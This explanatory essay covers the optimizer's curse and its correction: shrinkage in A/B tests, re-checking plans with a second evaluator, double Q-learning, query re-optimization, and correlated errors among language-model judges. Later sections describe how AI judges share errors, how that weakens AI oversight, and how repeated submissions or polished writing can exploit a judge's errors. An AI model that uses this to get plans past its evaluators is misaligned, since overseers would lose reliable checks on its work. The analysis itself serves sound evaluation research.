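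Kessler had no independent measurement of the true total, so the 41% depends on the assumption that true gains are normally distributed. In simulations based on Amazon's tests, shrinkage generally had less bias than the plain sum even when this assumption was wrong. Shrinkage did worse only if the company assumed that the variance in true gains was less than a quarter of its real value.

This kind of shrinkage works especially poorly when gains are heavy-tailed, because it reduces a rare breakthrough by the same proportion as an ordinary result. The hybrid method that Mudd and colleagues developed at Meta reduces large measured gains by a smaller proportion. For a measured gain x, it uses a prior mean of zero and a prior variance of (x² + τ²)/4, where τ² is the variance of true gains in past tests. If s and τ are both 3, ordinary shrinkage toward zero halves every gain, so 6 becomes 3 and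 30 becomes 15. The hybrid method turns 6 into 3.3 and 30 into 28.9.

Mudd and colleagues tested the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new users. They compared each estimate from the original experiment with the result of the repeat.

| Estimate | Average absolute error (× 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Measured gain | 1.280 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 1.121 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 |

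The hybrid method reduced the average error by 21%. Its real advantage may be larger, because the second results were also noisy and no method could have predicted that noise. But the comparison covers only single changes, not totals. In simulations where the assumed prior was exactly right, ordinary shrinkage did better.

A company can also avoid the bias by choosing changes with one set of users and measuring their gains with another. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, did this at Netflix to find out which rule for launching changes would have produced the largest total gain. They divided the users in each test into groups. For each group in turn, they applied the rule to the data from all the other groups and measured the chosen version's gain in the group left out. The resulting estimate is slightly too low because each choice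 uses less data than the company had. The bias in the plain sum shrinks only when each test has more users, so running more tests doesn't remove it.

Choosing changes by one measure and adding up their effects on another does not remove the bias either. Netflix often chooses by a *proxy*, a measure that responds faster than the long-term goal it wants to improve. People who click a lot may also be more likely to keep subscribing. If the group with the new version happens to contain more of these people, the change looks good on both measures even if it affects neither.

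Chou and colleagues compared three rules on 123 past tests. The existing rule was to launch the version with the largest significant gain in the old proxy. The second rule was the same but used a new proxy, and the third was to choose by the new proxy but accept a significant gain in either proxy. The third rule was far ahead of the second in the plain sums, but their corrected estimates were about equal. Compared with the existing rule, the third increased the estimated total by about 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. Netflix adopted it. The researchers had tried several other rules, so the 33% may be slightly too high.

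Correcting an estimate for bias often makes it noisier, which can make a decision harder. *Valuing Winners* points out that a manager may then no longer be confident that a new version beats the current one, even if it does. In its simulations, the uncorrected estimate was best when the options differed a lot, while estimating the gain from separate data had the least bias when they were similar.

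The methods from Amazon, Meta and Netflix all treat the gains from different tests as additive. Chou and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for many modest changes to different parts of a product, but note that it could fail if two changes do the same job. None of the three papers compares its corrected total with a holdout, so they don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from interactions or fading gains.

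## Judging the assembled plan as a whole

A company's holdout group measures a whole set of changes with data that played no part in choosing them. A planner can get a similar check before acting through *whole-plan re-evaluation*, which means asking a second evaluator to judge the assembled plan as a whole. The traveller could show the day-trip plan to a friend who knows the area. The friend might point out that a steep climb is unpleasant after a three-course lunch, which the guidebook's separate ratings could not show. The friend may also be wrong about the boat tour, but the traveller did not choose the tour because of the friend's opinion.

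The second benefit depends on how similar the two evaluators' errors are. Call the evaluator that guides the search A and the second one B. Across all possible plans, their errors e_A and e_B have standard deviations σA and σB and correlation c. If the errors are jointly normal, B's error splits into a part that follows A's and a remainder u:

e_B = c(σB/σA) · e_A + u

The multiplier is the covariance of the two errors, cσAσB, divided by the variance of A's error, σA². The remainder averages zero. If it is independent of true values and of A's errors on every plan, a search guided by A can't select for it, so it still averages zero for the chosen plan. Therefore

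B's expected error on the chosen plan = c(σB/σA) × A's inflation

In the example with ten slots and ten equally good options in each, A overvalues the chosen plan by 15.4σ. If B's errors are as large as A's, B overvalues the plan by 9.2σ when the correlation c is 0.6, and not at all when c is 0. If B's errors are twice as large as A's, a correlation of only 0.3 is enough for B to overvalue the plan by 9.2σ.

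A second guidebook that rates each stop separately would be a poor choice for B, because it leaves out the same interactions as the first. Suppose these missing interactions cause half of the variance in each guidebook's errors and the rest is independent noise. Then c is 0.5, and half of the inflation remains after the check.

### Four ways to use a second evaluator

The planner can use B to re-score only the winning plan, to reject plans below a threshold, to re-rank a shortlist, or to correct the estimates and plan again. The first three uses are easy to compare numerically.

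Suppose plans are worth 0 on average, and their true values, A's errors and B's errors each have a standard deviation of 2.83. A search guided by A returns ten very different plans, each with an estimate of 20. On average, half of that estimate is error, so the plans' true values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The forecast in the table is B's score for the plan the planner ends up with.

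| Procedure | Forecast, c = 0 | True value, c = 0 | Forecast, c = 0.6 | True value, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-score the first plan | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Take the first plan that scores at least 10 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Take the highest-scoring of the ten | 15.3 | 11.8 | 19.7 | 11.0 |

Re-scoring the chosen plan corrects the forecast of its value if the new errors are independent of those in the original scores. It doesn't change which plan the planner chose, but the corrected forecast is useful for deciding whether to carry out that plan at all.

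A veto improves the choice a little and takes little computation, since B scores only two plans on average before one passes. Re-ranking improves the choice more. But both procedures also select for B's errors, so they bring back a smaller optimizer's curse. With independent errors, the winner of the re-ranking has an average true value of 11.8. B overvalues it by 3.5 points on average, compared with 8.2 for A, which rated it 20. The planner can correct B's remaining bias by shrinking its score two thirds of the way toward 10.

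Errors that A and B share raise the forecast and make the shortlisted plans harder to tell apart. All ten plans have the same estimate from A, so the worst of them are the ones A overvalues most, and B tends to overvalue those too. At c = 0.6, a plan that is 1 point better than another gets a score from B that is only 0.4 points higher on average. The veto becomes almost useless, because B rejects fewer than one plan in a hundred.

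The fourth procedure changes the estimates that guide the search. Suppose the friend tells the traveller that the boat tour is worth 6 and that combining the restaurant and the hill lowers the day's value by 3 points. The traveller makes both corrections and searches again. The top plan is now castle, restaurant and swim, worth 21, which is the best day. Re-scoring alone would have given the original trip its correct value of 18.

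This works best if the planner can store a correction for a combination. A traveller who can store only separate values might subtract 1.5 points from both the restaurant and the hill. The search then finds the same trip but values it at 19.5, and the restaurant will also look worse than it is on every other day.

### Using up the second opinion

B's errors are harmless only if the planner doesn't keep submitting plans until B approves one. Suppose B wrongly approves a bad plan 5% of the time, and its errors are independent. A planner that submits 20 bad plans then has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. If it uses the rejections to adjust the next plan, it may need fewer attempts. After enough rounds, the search will have exploited B's errors too, and an unbiased forecast will require a third evaluator or fresh data.

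Reinforcement learning applies the same idea while the program is still learning. A program that learns the value of an action usually adds the immediate reward to the highest estimated value among the next actions, and that highest estimate is too high on average. *Double Q-learning*, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates learned from different experiences. For each update, the program chooses one set at random to change, uses that set to pick the next action, and takes the action's value from the other set.

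This *double estimator* is right on average if all the next actions are equally good and the two sets have independent errors. Otherwise it underestimates the best action's value, because the action chosen using the first set is sometimes worse. In the earlier example with three options whose true values are two standard deviations apart, the best option has a value of 2, but the chosen option's true value averages 1.84, so a double estimator would also average 1.84. Splitting the experience in half also makes each set noisier.

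### Checking a query plan and planning again

*Sampling-Based Query Re-Optimization* (Wu, Naughton and Singh, 2016) adds the fourth procedure to PostgreSQL. Before running a query, the program tries the chosen plan on a random 5% sample of each table. The chance that both rows of a matching pair are sampled is 1 in 400, so the program multiplies the number of matches it finds between two tables by 400. The samples consist of real rows, so they reflect correlations that PostgreSQL misses when it multiplies separate selectivities. Sampling is too slow to use on the thousands of plans in a search, but it is fast enough to use on the chosen plan.

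The loop has four steps:

1. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimated cost.
2. The program runs this plan on the samples and estimates the size of each join in it.
3. The planner replaces its own estimates for those joins with the sampled ones and searches again.
4. If it picks the same plan as before, the loop stops. Otherwise the program checks the new plan.

A correction applies to every plan that contains the same join, so checking one plan can correct the costs of many others.

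The planner can't alternate between two plans forever. If a new plan contains only joins that the program has already checked, the check adds no information, so the planner searches with the same numbers, picks the same plan again, and the loop ends. Every further round must therefore check at least one new join, and a query has a finite number of possible joins.

To estimate how many rounds this takes, Wu and colleagues imagine the N possible join orders in a queue, sorted by estimated cost. Each check marks the plan at the front and puts it back at a random position, and the process ends when a marked plan reaches the front. After k checks the chance of this is k/N, so a repeat becomes more likely with each check. The expected number of rounds grows only with the square root of N, and is about 39 for 1,000 join orders. Real queries needed far fewer rounds in the tests, where all finished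 within ten and most in one or two.

The final plan also has the lowest sampled cost of all the plans the loop tried. When the loop stops, the program has checked every join in those plans, so the planner is comparing them on equal terms. If the sampled costs rank plans correctly, the final plan is at least as fast as the original. It may not be the fastest possible, because the loop catches underestimated costs but may never check an excellent plan whose cost is overestimated.

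Wu and colleagues first tested the loop on TPC-H, a standard benchmark with artificial data. Most queries kept their original plan, but two long ones ran faster, one dropping from 4,446 seconds to 932 and the other from almost six hours to less than an hour.

They then built an "optimizer torture test" out of strongly correlated data. Each table has two identical columns. The queries select rows by one column and join tables on the other. If a query selects the value 0 in four tables and 1 in a fifth, no rows can match across all five. But the four tables with 0 produce about 100 million rows when joined. A good plan starts with the join that produces no rows and finishes immediately. PostgreSQL can't identify this join because it gives the same size estimate whether or not the values match.

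PostgreSQL's original plans often took hundreds or thousands of seconds. After the loop, every query finished in under a second. Two commercial systems, run without the loop, had much the same trouble. Wu and colleagues concede that such queries are contrived and rarely occur in practice. On 29 queries from another benchmark, TPC-DS, they found no remarkable improvement, partly because the size estimates for several of the slow queries were already accurate.

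Even on TPC-H, the loop could make plans worse before it finished. For the six-hour query, the second and third rounds produced plans much slower than the original. The planner had corrected its estimates for the joins in the first plan, then switched to joins it still underestimated. This was the "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance" that IBM's engineers had seen. The next rounds corrected those estimates too, but a program that stopped after one correction would have run a slower plan than the one it started with. Wu and colleagues suggest that if time runs out, the program should use the plan with the lowest sampled cost so far.

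The other weakness came from an error that both evaluators shared. On a version of the data with very uneven values, two queries became slower after replanning. Replanning still put the sampled sizes through PostgreSQL's cost formula, whose default settings didn't suit the computer. After Wu and colleagues adjusted the settings, both queries improved significantly.

A database can also replan while a query is running if a result is much larger or smaller than expected. Perron, Shang and colleagues (2019), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Re-optimization*, simulated a simple version of this on the Join Order Benchmark. It cut the total time for the 20 slowest queries by 27%, most of what perfect size estimates would have achieved. Giving PostgreSQL perfect estimates only for joins of up to three tables brought almost no improvement. The planner still had thousands of wrong estimates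 for larger joins, and it could choose a bad plan if just one such plan had a low enough estimate.

### Whether AI-made plans have independent judges

The query planner had a second evaluator that used the actual data. For a research plan or a business strategy written by a language model, the easiest second evaluator to find is another language model, and whether that helps depends on c.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to about 12,000. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same design gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models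 from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it got wrong itself. A weak judge may therefore reject plans that are better than any it would have made.

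Similarity also affects how judges score longer answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own on a multiple-choice version of the test, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores are deserved, because good models resemble each other by giving the same correct answers. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

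These were models from 2025 or earlier, but newer measurements show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

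Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on a different task as well, choosing the better of two responses.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten openly available judges, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompts or training runs did not remove the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors. The results can't show how much of this overlap comes from the judges and how much from unstated conventions among the human raters.

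If the correlations from the two panels also held for whole plans, and the errors were equally large, a second model would leave 6.0σ or 3.2σ of the 15.4σ inflation. These figures are rough because the studies measured right and wrong answers to ordinary questions, while a search looks for extreme cases, where the errors could be more or less alike.

Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't lower that figure. If nine judges each overvalue the chosen plan by 6.0σ on average, their average score is too high by the same amount. Averaging only reduces the random variation around that error. Voting can even be worse than using one good judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that missed a question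 chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

A check that draws on different information is more promising than another opinion. A program can run proposed code against tests, or try a plan on a sample as Wu and colleagues did. Many plans don't allow such a check in advance, so someone has to read and judge them.

### Judging research proposals

A research proposal is a plan that has to be judged as a whole, because a good method can be wasted on the wrong question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models judge proposals for AI safety research. It used experienced researchers' preferences as the standard because nobody knew how the projects would turn out.

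A language model wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

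The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's preference on 60% of the pairs. The other models were not clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with it on 77%. If the better of two plans is worth 2 points more, a judge who is right 60% of the time chooses plans worth 0.2 points more on average than a coin toss would, and one who is right 77% of the time chooses plans worth 0.54 points more.

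Some of the models' errors had little to do with the research. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also paid too much attention to whether a proposal answered the original question, although the instructions told them not to. On 18 pairs written for the same question, hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points.

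The researchers were also unreliable. Before the discussions, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time across all confidence levels, hardly more than chance. They misread proposals, expected different things from the same technique, and disagreed about how to weigh novelty against importance. Agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgments after a discussion. The 77% applies only to pairs with a clear difference in score. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and a commenter on the *TASTE* post thought that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

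### When values for the parts are better

People and programs that judge whole plans have much less to learn from than those that value each part separately, because past plans usually include each part many times but hardly ever the new combination. Judging a plan as a whole may therefore produce larger errors than adding up the values of its parts, as happened in the sepsis simulator when records were scarce.

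A finished proposal can also persuade through its writing, which a language model can improve without improving the idea. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written research proposals with papers researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed the papers least in presentation and most in expected success. A judge who relies on presentation would therefore miss much of the difference, and a search for the highest-rated proposal could make this worse by selecting for polish. Asking separate questions about each part, such as whether the necessary data exist, leaves less room for polish to affect the rating.

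Summing the part values is more accurate than judging the whole plan when the sum's errors, including the interactions it leaves out, are smaller than the judge's. Suppose a plan has ten parts, the error in each part's value is independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the omitted interactions have a standard deviation of 1 across plans. The sum's error then has a variance of 10 × 0.25 + 1 = 3.5, or a standard deviation of 1.9. A judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 would more often pick the worse of two random plans. If the interactions had a standard deviation of 4 instead, the standard deviation of the sum's error would rise to 4.3, and the judge would be more accurate.

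Even the noisier judge is useful if its errors are independent of the sum's. In the first case, a weighted average that puts 72% on the sum and 28% on the judge has an error of only 1.6. But those weights are right for a plan picked at random. After a search, the sum is too high on average, and the weighted average would keep 72% of that inflation. The planner has to shrink the sum before combining it with the judge's score.
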